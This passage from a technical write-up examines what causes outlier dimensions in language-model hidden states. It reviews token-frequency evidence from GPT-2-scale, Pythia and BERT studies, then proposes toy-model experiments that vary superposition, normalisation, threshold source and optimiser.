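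A search for unusually long vectors would therefore miss a direction that is large because its feature fires often. That matters little in this example, because the most frequent feature fires with probability 0.005 and contributes only about half as much along its direction as an average direction carries.

Much stronger inequality in feature frequencies should produce a large direction. With ε = 2 and one feature active on average, the formula for the firing probabilities gives 61% for the most frequent feature and 15% for the second. If all vectors had length 1, about 61% of the hidden state's mean square would come from the first feature. Guo and colleagues also trained models in this setting and found that vector lengths varied continuously with rank and no longer fell into two groups. They report the vectors but not the hidden states, so the large direction is predicted from the frequencies,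 not measured.

### A dimension that encodes token frequencies

In a language model, the overall frequencies of tokens can have a similar effect to an always-active feature, because they are a reasonable guess in any context. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers*, a blog post by larry-dial, follows an example from the first training step. The model has 768 hidden dimensions and 11 layers, with no biases in its linear or output layers. By step 600, dimension 275 had a large negative average. If the normalised hidden state pointed entirely in the negative direction of this dimension, the model would assign each token a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency.

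The post traces this to the initial embedding of one token, "the", which makes up 3.36% of the training text. The embedding's values were drawn at random, and the most extreme was −3.72, in dimension 275. Dimension 275's initial average over the text was −0.22, one of the furthest from zero among the 768 dimensions. "The" contributed 0.0336 × −3.72 = −0.125, more than half of that average.

A feedback loop then amplified the imbalance:

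1. On the first step, training could change only the output weights, because the layers did not yet add anything to the residual stream. Tokens that often follow "the" got more negative weights on dimension 275, and most others got more positive ones. Only about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens moved in the negative direction, but they included many of the most common.
2. On the second step, feedforward neurons began to push hidden states towards the output weights of the correct next tokens. Those tokens were mostly common ones with negative weights, so 98% of hidden states moved further in the negative direction.
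3. Almost every hidden state now had a negative value in dimension 275. The next updates to the output weights therefore favoured tokens that are common after almost any token, not just after "the".

Dimensions 360 and 573 went through a similar process. Dimension 360 favours tokens that begin a document, and dimension 573 favours pieces from the middle of words. The direction that best reproduces the token frequencies has about half its magnitude in dimension 275 and a quarter in each of dimensions 360 and 573. Its cross-entropy loss is 7.73, compared with 7.66 for the exact frequencies and 10.8 for a uniform guess.

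The feedback loop explains why a shared direction grows, but not why so much of it ended up in one coordinate. An embedding of 768 standard normal values has a length of about 27.7, so a coordinate of −3.72 is only 13% of that length. A training process that treated all directions alike would have amplified the rest of the shared direction too. An optimiser that scales each parameter separately could explain this concentration, and the initial embedding would then determine which coordinate becomes large.

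The post attributes the effect partly to the missing output bias, which could have encoded the frequencies directly. This is plausible, but the post does not compare models with and without an output bias. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the output bias barely changes during standard training. If so, a model may put the frequencies in its hidden state even when it has an output bias.

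### The digit-prediction model

The same post uses a much smaller model to show why a dimension with large, consistent values captures a common pattern. The model predicts the next digit in a random sequence where 9 is ten times as likely as 0 and the current digit provides no information about the next. It has no layers. Each digit has an input vector and an output vector, and the score, or logit, for a possible next digit is the inner product of the current digit's input vector and the possible next digit's output vector. Output vectors start at zero, and training uses stochastic gradient descent.

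With two dimensions and ordinary random input vectors, the model spread the frequencies over both dimensions. When the first entry of every input vector started at 10, the model encoded the frequencies entirely in the first dimension, and the output weights on the second stayed at zero.

The first update to an output weight is proportional to the average input value in its dimension. That average is 10 in the first dimension but typically about 0.36 in magnitude in the second, because positive and negative values largely cancel there. The weight then multiplies the input again to produce a logit, so the shared part of the prediction initially grows nearly 800 times as fast in the first dimension as in the second (100/0.13).

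A variant added one exception, in which a 9 always follows a 3. The large dimension still captured the pattern common to all digits, while the second dimension contributed more to the exception.

The basic task doesn't involve superposition. The model has only two dimensions for ten digits, but the task doesn't require it to represent each digit separately, and a version with one dimension also learned the frequencies. However, the experimenter set the large value by hand, so the result shows that the model learns the common pattern in a dimension that is already large, but not that frequencies alone would make a dimension grow.

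### Frequent tokens in large models

Macocco and colleagues found the same function in the last layer of much larger models. They ran eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

Pythia-12B had 36 outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero reduced the share of next tokens it predicted correctly from 43.0% to 34.3%, and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero had almost no effect. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" for almost a third of the passages.

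These dimensions favour common tokens even when the context does not. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", correctly or not, the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit for "the", and the remaining dimensions had to outweigh them. The outlier dimensions therefore work much like an output bias. Pythia-12B's final LayerNorm also has an actual bias, and 20 of that bias's 39 unusually large entries are in outlier dimensions. This bias evidently doesn't prevent outliers and may even help create them.

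Only five of the eight models clearly showed this pattern. Setting OPT-13B's four outlier dimensions to zero reduced its accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%, an important exception because OPT is one of the families in which Dettmers and colleagues reported very large outliers. Most last-layer outliers were also not outliers in earlier layers, whereas the dimensions Dettmers and colleagues described run through the whole network. The frequency explanation is therefore strong for the last layer of some models but much weaker for the residual stream in general.

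At step 500 of training, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted common words such as "the" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions. This suggests that a model can favour common tokens without outlier dimensions, even if it later uses them to do so.

### Earlier evidence from BERT

The link between outliers and frequency goes back to Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In some layers, the size of a hidden state's values in the outlier dimensions correlated with how often its token occurs in the training text.

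To test for a causal link, they trained three small BERT models on differently prepared text. They measured accuracy on a language inference task before and after disabling each model's most damaging outlier:

| Training text | Full model | Outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after sentences, with many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

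The third model depended least on its outliers, which supports the idea that frequency matters. But its text was corrupted and the model was worse overall, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The second model is harder to explain by frequency alone, because it was trained on about a tenth as many separators and yet depended more on its outlier. The experiment also measured the damage from disabling outliers, not their size.

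Removing BERT's outliers shifted its predictions toward more common tokens, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found in most of their models. They suggest that the results may differ because the model types and definitions of an outlier differ. Frequency seems to influence outliers in both cases, but the outliers can't all have the same function.

### A default guess can also damp evidence

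Uneven frequency and noise suppression are competing explanations for why a large direction exists. Common tokens would be a good default guess even if no features overlapped. But a single direction could both encode a default guess and reduce the influence of unreliable evidence.

Liu, Arora and colleagues show how a model can adjust its reliance on the default. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a direction in the output matrix that approximately encodes overall token frequencies. A prediction then has the form

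probability of a token ∝ (overall frequency)^λ × (effect of context)

where λ measures how far the final hidden state points in that direction. The default has its full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. The value of λ fell as a coherent passage went on, but stayed high when the words were in random order. It rose again when one article abruptly gave way to another.

This differs from the constant push that Macocco and colleagues describe, but the results don't conflict. The frequency direction can include many ordinary coordinates, which may vary with context while the outlier dimensions stay nearly constant.

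A larger default also shrinks the evidence from context, because the final normalisation divides both by a number that grows with the default. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al.) identifies neurons that use the final LayerNorm in a similar way to scale down the logits. It also describes separate neurons linked to token frequency, so a model need not combine the two functions in one direction.

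Damping all the evidence does not separate signal from interference, but it is still a sensible response to noise. Suppose a quantity varies around its mean μ with variance s², and a readout r adds independent noise with variance σ². The best linear estimate is

μ + (r − μ) s²/(s² + σ²)

When the two variances are equal, the estimate lies halfway between the mean and the readout. More noise moves it closer to the mean. Superposition could therefore increase a model's reliance on a default by adding interference, even if uneven frequencies created the default direction. None of these studies varied interference to test this. Random word order also makes a context uninformative, but not because features overlap.

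### Excluding frequency as a cause

A toy experiment can exclude frequency as a cause only if every feature has the same firing probability, distribution of strengths and importance. Equal firing probabilities aren't enough, because a feature that is ten times as strong when active adds 100 times as much to the mean square. The input must also have no entry that is always on, such as a constant or a start token.

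Features should also fire independently. If exactly one of 100 features fires on each input, each has a probability of only 0.01, but a component shared by all 100 vectors would appear in every hidden state.

If the model predicts categories, as a language model does, those categories must be equally common too. Otherwise, training favors a default guess even when the input features are perfectly balanced.

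Finally, the starting weights should not favour any direction. Equal frequencies help because random values average out. If all 50,000 tokens in the GPT-2-scale model had been equally common, the largest average starting value among its 768 dimensions would typically have been about 0.014 in magnitude, compared with 0.22 for dimension 275. Some imbalance would remain, so the experiment should use several random seeds. Even with all this held equal, the hidden state can have a large direction because features are never negative, so the random-weight baseline is still necessary.

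## Which experiments would settle the question?

An experiment to settle the question would have to change only the number of features in the standard toy model and look for outliers in the hidden state. The experiment proposed below tests the standard model first, then changes the normalisation, the source of the threshold and the optimiser. Its expected results are calculated from the model equations.

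### The core test

The core test is to train models with m = 64 hidden dimensions and n = 32, 64, 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 features. All features have the same importance, firing probability and distribution of strengths. The models have an output bias and no normalisation. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all directions in the hidden space alike.

Features outnumber dimensions when n is at least 128, but the model needs a threshold only when n is at least 512, where it can store more than two features per dimension.

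Increasing the number of features n at a fixed firing probability p also increases how many are active at once. At p = 0.1, going from 512 to 2,048 features raises the average number active from 51 to 205. If a large direction grew, the cause could be this extra activity rather than more crowding. The test therefore runs every n at p = 0.1, at p = 0.01, and at p = 4/n, which keeps four features active on average.

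| Features n | Active on average at p = 0.1 | Active on average at p = 0.01 | p with four active | Interference with four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 128 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 51 | 5.1 | 0.0078 | 0.135 |
| 2,048 | 205 | 20 | 0.0020 | 0.142 |
| 8,192 | 819 | 82 | 0.0005 | 0.144 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the interference in one readout, for feature vectors of length 1 that cover the space evenly. It hardly grows after n = 512, but the number of inactive outputs that could give false signals keeps growing, from 508 to 8,188.

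Also, only the series with four active features keeps packing more features into the hidden space over the whole range of n. By the rough estimate from Guo and colleagues, 64 dimensions can represent about 280 features at p = 0.1 and 1,400 at p = 0.01, so raising n beyond those values would mostly add features that the model drops. With four active features, the same estimate implies that about 30 dimensions are enough to represent all 8,192.

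In this series, p falls as n rises. A separate check can avoid this drawback by holding n at 512 and p at 0.0078 while reducing m from 512 to 64.

If superposition alone produces no outlier, the direction with the largest mean square should stand out less as the number of features, n, passes the number of dimensions, m. When four features are active and each has its own dimension, the mean square along the hidden state's average is about four times that along any perpendicular direction, because features are never negative. From n = 128 on, the feature vectors can sum to zero, which brings the ratio close to 1.

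A coordinate could reasonably count as an outlier if its mean absolute value is at least 10 times the median across coordinates and its values are large on most inputs. For a constant direction at a random angle in 64 dimensions, the largest coordinate is typically about 4 times the median, so a lower cutoff would often count directions that aren't aligned with any coordinate. The median should cover only coordinates in use, because at n = 32 a model could give each feature its own coordinate and leave the other 32 empty, which could bring the median close to zero and greatly inflate the ratio.

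### Adding normalisation, a hidden constant or Adam

The full grid combines the 18 settings of the core test with four kinds of normalisation, four threshold sources and three optimisers, for a total of 864 settings.

The experiment should compare models with no normalisation to models that apply RMSNorm, LayerNorm or a pointwise tanh to the hidden state before the decoder. Each version should have one gain shared by all coordinates and no bias. Dynamic Tanh, which *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced, learns a separate gain and bias for every coordinate. Those biases would give the model a hidden constant even in settings that are supposed to have none.

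The normalisers still differ in some ways. LayerNorm removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which leaves 63 dimensions, so n = 64 already forces some overlap. Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so it can favour the coordinate axes even under SGD. It also shrinks large values while barely changing ordinary ones. If the scale inside the tanh is 1, an entry of 0.14 becomes 0.139 and an entry of 10 becomes almost exactly 1. The experimenter should therefore measure outliers before the tanh as well as after it.

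*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Dynamic Tanh reduced the top activations of a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. That result concerns massive activations. Repeating the experiment in a toy model would show whether Dynamic Tanh also shrinks a constant that is present across all inputs.

The threshold can come from the output bias b, from a learned vector c added to the hidden state before normalisation (h = Wx + c), from both, or from neither. Having both sources matters most in normalised models. If c still grows when an output bias is available, it probably serves a purpose other than setting a threshold, such as preserving feature strengths.

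Each run uses SGD, Adam, or Adam in a rotated basis. For the rotated basis, the experimenter draws a fixed random rotation R of the 64 hidden coordinates, writes W = RᵀV, and trains V with Adam. If Adam aligns a heavy direction with the axes along which it scales its steps, the large coordinate should appear in Rh and not in h. *S2D* (2026) attributes the extreme size of outliers, as well as their alignment, mainly to the optimiser. A heavy direction that was equally large under SGD and Adam would contradict the claim about size for the toy model.

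Rotation could also make Adam train worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating all of a network's parameters together hurt Adam's performance in every setting tested, but that rotating only among the weights leading to one output preserved it. The toy model needs only the second kind of rotation, since R mixes the 64 weights that lead to each output. Even so, the two versions of Adam should reach the same loss before anyone compares their outliers.

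*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) provides a check on the optimisers. Singh trained pairs of transformers whose initial attention weights differed only by a rotation that left their outputs unchanged. Under Adam, the pairs separated at the first step, and the products of their query and key weights ended up 56% apart. Under gradient descent, the pairs stayed as close as runs that differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million. In the toy model, runs that start from W and RW should stay equally close under SGD. If they don't, something other than the optimiser favours particular coordinates.

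Singh also tests a version of Adam with one step size for all parameters, which adapts during training but is unaffected by rotations of the hidden space. It could replace SGD where SGD is too slow. A version with one step size per feature vector would show whether Adam's effect depends on using different step sizes for different hidden coordinates or only for different features.

A further test would raise ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor, which makes Adam's steps more like those of gradient descent. If Adam causes the alignment in the toy model, the largest coordinate should shrink gradually as ε rises. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), an earlier version of He and colleagues' paper, found that raising ε reduced outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters.

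### Controls for superposition and noise

Models with n = 32 are the basic control because they have enough dimensions to give each feature its own, with some left over for a constant. An outlier that is equally large at n = 32 and n = 2,048 does not depend on superposition.

A second control keeps n = 32 but adds noise that matches the interference at n = 2,048:

h = Wx + sξ

Here s is the root mean square length of the feature vectors, and ξ is Gaussian noise. On an input with k active features, ξ has variance 0.005k in every direction, so with four active features it has the same standard deviation as the interference, 0.142. The factor s keeps the noise in proportion to the signal, so lengthening the vectors doesn't reduce the noise's relative effect.

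If an outlier appears with this noise but not without it, noise in general is enough to produce one. If an outlier appears at n = 2,048 but not in the noisy control, something specific to overlapping features causes it.

The 32-feature control is an imperfect match for the 2,048-feature model because false signals can appear on fewer outputs. With four features active, the control has 28 inactive outputs and the larger model has 2,044. Multiplying the control's error on inactive outputs by 73 gives those outputs the same total weight in both models. The control would still have fewer outputs to read a shared constant, which matters under weight decay.

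A version that takes more compute removes both differences by keeping 2,048 features and widening the hidden layer to 2,560 dimensions. It has the same features, inputs and outputs as the crowded model, but enough dimensions to represent the features without overlap. This control works best without normalisation, because noise in 2,560 directions would add enough length to dominate the divisor.

### Deleting, averaging and shrinking the direction

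Finding a large direction doesn't show that the model uses it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, sparse autoencoder directions closely matched 22 known features of a toy model. But 17 of the 22 matched units in a badly trained autoencoder, and two in a well-trained one, never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect.

The equivalent test here intervenes on the hidden state. Let u be a unit vector along the candidate direction, z = u·h the value along it, and z̄ the average of z over inputs. The interventions are:

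- delete the direction: h − zu
- replace it by its mean: h − (z − z̄)u
- shrink it by half: h − ½zu

The experimenter then measures the squared error separately for active outputs and for inactive outputs, where any positive value is a false signal. If the direction supplies a fixed threshold, one error should rise as the other falls.

The table gives approximate values for 2,048 features, four of them active, with vectors of length 1 and a threshold of 0.36, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the interference. A hidden constant supplies the whole threshold.

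| Intervention | Threshold left | Error on inactive outputs | Error on active outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Replace by mean | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Shrink by half | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Delete | 0 | 21 | 0.07 |

Deleting the constant multiplies the error on inactive outputs by about 400, but it makes the active outputs more accurate because the constant no longer reduces them. A trained model would have slightly longer vectors to compensate for the threshold, so its active outputs would overshoot after the deletion and their error would fall less. Total loss alone would show only that deletion is harmful and miss the improvement on active outputs.

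Replacing the activation along the direction with its mean tests whether the direction provides a fixed threshold or one that rises with total activity. If the threshold rises with activity, the replacement should increase false signals when many features are active and weaken true signals when few are. The replacement would also cause errors if the direction simply stored one feature, but mostly in that feature's output.

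With normalisation, each intervention needs two versions. One removes the direction from the decoder's input but keeps the original divisor, and the other removes it only from the divisor. If the constant supplies a threshold, it works through the decoder, so removing it from the decoder's input should cause false signals. If it preserves feature strengths, it works through the divisor, so removing it from the divisor should distort active outputs even at n = 32.

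All these tests show what a trained model depends on, which may not be why the direction grew. Changing the model during training provides better evidence of why it grew. For example, the experimenter could train a model with only a hidden constant and add an output bias halfway through. If weight decay applies to the constant but not to the new bias, a constant that served only as a threshold should shrink. Qiu and colleagues made a similar substitution in transformers by adding learned scales before normalisation.

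Another useful experiment would vary only the penalty for false signals, by multiplying the error on inactive outputs by 0.1, 1 or 10. This changes the best threshold while n, m and p stay the same. A direction that suppresses noise should grow as the penalty rises, whereas one that preserves strengths should not.

### Predictions

The hypotheses make different predictions about where a large direction appears and how it changes with n. The last column of the table below assumes that four features are active on average.

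| Hypothesis | Where a large direction appears | At n = 32 | At n = 32 with added noise | From n = 512 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition alone is enough | Standard model, once n exceeds 64 | No | No | Grows |
| Any noise is enough | Standard model, given noise | No | Yes | Levels off if noise strength sets its size |
| It replaces a missing threshold | Hidden constant, no output bias | No | Yes | About doubles under weight decay |
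| It preserves feature strengths | RMSNorm or LayerNorm with a hidden constant | Yes | Yes | Stays about the same |
| It rescales interference | RMSNorm or LayerNorm | No | Yes | Grows if more false signals require more rescaling |
| Uneven frequency causes it | Nowhere in the grid, because all features are equal | No | No | No change |

A separate run can test the frequency hypothesis by making one feature active on every input. If the hypothesis is right, that feature's direction should be large at n = 32 too.

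This table omits Adam because another cause probably has to create a heavy direction first. Adam should then mainly affect how that direction lines up with the coordinates. Under the missing-threshold hypothesis, with n = 2,048, separate decoder weights and weight decay, the predicted constant has a length of about 4, which is 28 times the root mean square along an ordinary direction. If the constant lay at a random angle, the largest coordinate would be about four times the median one. If Adam aligned it fully with one coordinate, the ratio would be about 35.

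The next table lists the interactions, meaning how the effect of n should depend on each other factor.

| Hypothesis | n and normalisation | n and threshold source | n and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition alone is enough | n has an effect without normalisation | n has an effect even with an output bias | n has an effect on the heavy direction under SGD |
| It replaces a missing threshold | Normalisation is not needed | n matters only with a hidden constant and no free output bias | Adam turns a heavier direction into a larger coordinate |
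| It preserves feature strengths | Normalisation has about the same effect at every n | A hidden constant is needed at every n | Adam enlarges the coordinate at every n |
| It rescales interference | Normalisation has a larger effect at larger n | An output bias should not remove the effect | Adam turns a heavier direction into a larger coordinate |
| Adam alone is enough | Normalisation is not needed | The source is irrelevant | Adam has about the same effect at every n |

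An experimenter can measure an interaction by comparing how much the logarithm of the coordinate ratio increases from n = 64 to n = 2,048 with and without the factor. A difference near zero means the factor and superposition act independently. A large difference would support the claim that superposition contributes to outliers when the factor is present, even if it has no effect in the standard model.

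### Weights, training length and baselines

The core test uses the same weights to encode and decode. Separate decoder weights can undo any rescaling of a hidden coordinate, so the coordinate's size depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and weight decay. In models with separate weights, the experimenter can rescale each coordinate so that its encoder and decoder weights have the same sum of squares, and report the results before and after rescaling.

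Tied weights complicate the settings with a hidden constant, because active features cancel part of the constant. With a threshold of 0.36 and four active features, the constant must have a length of at least 1.7. A large constant in a tied model may therefore result from the tying.

The core test should have no weight decay. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how much superposition their models had, so adding it could change the number of stored features as well as the size of an outlier. Runs with weight decay therefore need a direct count of recoverable features. Shi and colleagues propose such a count per dimension, which they call the packing degree. A feature counts if a given kind of decoder recovers its value with an error below a set fraction of the feature's variance.

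Training length matters because sparse features appear in few training examples. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a sweep with 20 features in 20 dimensions, which should have found no superposition. At a sparsity of 0.99, 82% of features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but after 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension. Stopping too soon could also miss an outlier dimension that grows slowly.

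Guo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using n inputs in each batch. With four features active, each feature fires about four times per step, whatever n is. With a fixed batch of 1,024 inputs, each of 8,192 features would fire only once every two steps. A batch of n inputs, or 1,024 if that is larger, is therefore a good choice. Training should continue until the loss, the number of represented features and the outlier measures have all stopped changing.

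Every setting also needs its own untrained baseline. With four active features and random weights, the largest mean square in any direction is about 3.3 times the average at n = 128, but only about 1.2 times at n = 8,192. Using a single baseline for all values of n would make the models with large n look unusually even.

Guo and colleagues' random-projection model would be a useful second baseline. It keeps random directions fixed and trains only one shared vector length and one shared bias. Training therefore adapts the model's filter to the noise but can't create any special direction.

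### Seeds, cost and a cheaper version

The core test may well find no outliers, so it needs enough random seeds to make that result convincing. If outliers developed in a fifth of runs, five seeds would miss them about a third of the time, and 20 seeds about 1% of the time. Finding none in 20 runs would still be compatible with outliers developing in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

The experimenter should report every run. For some of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models per setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. This is sensible for finding the best arrangement of features, but it could hide an outlier that develops in only a few runs.

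Settings that use the same n and p should share starting weights and data order wherever possible, so that each comparison is between two runs that differ in one factor. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, compared transformer variants this way because differences between seeds were large compared with the effects.

Running five seeds for each of the 864 settings would take 4,320 runs, more than the 3,200 in the sweep by Ivanov and colleagues. One training step takes about 10mnB arithmetic operations, where B is the batch size. At 30,000 steps per run, the whole grid needs about 10¹⁸ operations, or 28 hours on a processor that sustains 10 trillion per second. If SGD needs 16 times as many steps as Adam, as it did in Caples and Neuhaus's transformer, the total rises to about a week.

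Actual runs could take several times longer, because the computer must also generate the data and move it through memory. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that training a sparse autoencoder on 200 million synthetic inputs takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor. By comparison, an Adam run with 8,192 features would use 246 million inputs.

Runs with 8,192 features account for 93% of the arithmetic, so a cheaper version should use few of them:

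1. Run the core test with 20 seeds for each n up to 2,048 and five seeds for n = 8,192. This takes 315 runs.
2. Change one factor at a time, with four features active, n = 64, 128, 512 and 2,048, and five seeds. The eight possible changes take 160 runs.
3. Test four combinations at the same values of n, for another 80 runs. Two replace the output bias with a hidden constant and use either Adam or rotated Adam. The other two use RMSNorm with both threshold sources, and either Adam or SGD.

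These 555 runs would need about 13 hours at the same speed. The third stage is essential because some causes have an effect only in combination. For example, a model with RMSNorm and an output bias has nothing to produce a hidden constant, so changing the normalisation alone can't test whether a constant preserves feature strengths.

The controls with n = 32 add few operations. The wide control takes a lot of compute and is worth running only if the noisy control gives a positive result. If the third stage shows a strong interaction, an experimenter can then run the neighbouring settings of the full grid.

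### A residual model with several layers

The standard toy model can't test whether many layers share one large value as a switch. A small residual model could do this without most of a transformer's other machinery:

h_{l+1} = h_l + V_l · ReLU(U_l · N(h_l) + b_l)

Here N is the normalisation, if any, and U_l and V_l are layer l's read and write weights. The model starts from h_0 = Wx. Its task should require computation as well as storage, because otherwise the layers could leave the hidden state unchanged. For example, the model could reconstruct the original features and also indicate whether certain pairs of them are active together, with some later outputs depending on earlier ones.

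The experiment could compare models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers. If all the layers use a shared constant and weight decay sets its size, then by the fourth-root formula the constant should be about 1.7 times as long with eight layers as with one. The experimenter should also delete the constant at the input to one layer at a time. The deletion should matter at many layers if they share the constant as a switch, but mostly at the end if the constant only helps the final prediction.

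Another test, suggested by Wang's experiments, would add an explicit filter to the toy model. Wang added gates that weaken a token's value vector according to its content, so that an attention head can suppress interference. In models that already had a way for heads to attend to nothing, a gate based on the vector's length gave almost no benefit at 10 million parameters but lowered the loss by 0.0084 nats at 350 million. Gates based only on the value vectors left the attention sink in place. In the residual toy model, a similar gate on each layer's input should shrink an outlier dimension if the dimension exists to suppress noise.

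Attention should be added only in later experiments, because heads with nothing relevant to attend to are another cause of large activations. If outlier dimensions appeared in a model with attention, they would be hard to attribute to interference.

Interventions also need more care in models with several layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examines has large dimensions whose values are nearly the same for every input token. These dimensions dominate the normalisation divisor, so a small relative error in one disturbs all the others at the next normalisation step. To avoid this, the paper holds the large dimensions at their average over the text. Doing the same at every layer of the toy model would test whether their variation matters, without letting a disturbed divisor affect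 the whole network.

The last step would be to train the toy model on more realistic data, such as the standard SynthSAEBench data, which have 16,384 features with correlations, a hierarchy and very uneven frequencies. The benchmark builds hidden states from fixed feature directions and a constant vector of length 0.5. An experimenter should use only its feature values and let the model learn its own directions, because otherwise the hidden states would contain a constant that training did not create. The experimenter should also add uneven frequencies, correlations and hierarchy separately, since each could produce a large direction by itself.

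### Ambiguous results

If the standard model trained with SGD developed a heavy direction but no large coordinate, superposition would have produced the large activation but not an outlier dimension. Repeating the run with Adam would show whether the optimiser concentrates that activation in one coordinate, and the noisy control would show whether overlap was necessary.

If outlier dimensions grow at fixed p but not with four active features, that would suggest total activity is the cause. But inputs with more active features also cause more interference, so noise suppression could still explain the growth. The noisy control could separate these explanations if the experimenter varied the noise and the number of active features independently.

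A difference between normalisers would be hard to interpret if the models also stored different numbers of features. RMSNorm without a constant loses information about feature strengths, so it could change which features are worth storing. The comparison is fair only between models with a similar packing degree, and ideally a similar loss.

Small coordinate ratios, between about 2 and 5, could come from a constant at a random angle, from an uneven packing of features, or from chance. Running more seeds and rotating the hidden state would help separate these causes. If the direction is real but not aligned with a coordinate axis, the top eigenvalue should stay high in every run while the largest coordinate changes.

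If an outlier appears only when Adam, a hidden constant and more than 128 features are combined, that would support the idea that superposition contributes to outliers. It would not show that language models develop outliers for the same reason, because the experimenter would have added the constant and left out the output bias.

If the models had converged and clearly stored more features than dimensions, a null result in the core test would be strong evidence that superposition alone is not enough to produce outlier dimensions. It would provide little evidence about a switch shared across layers, which only the residual model can test.
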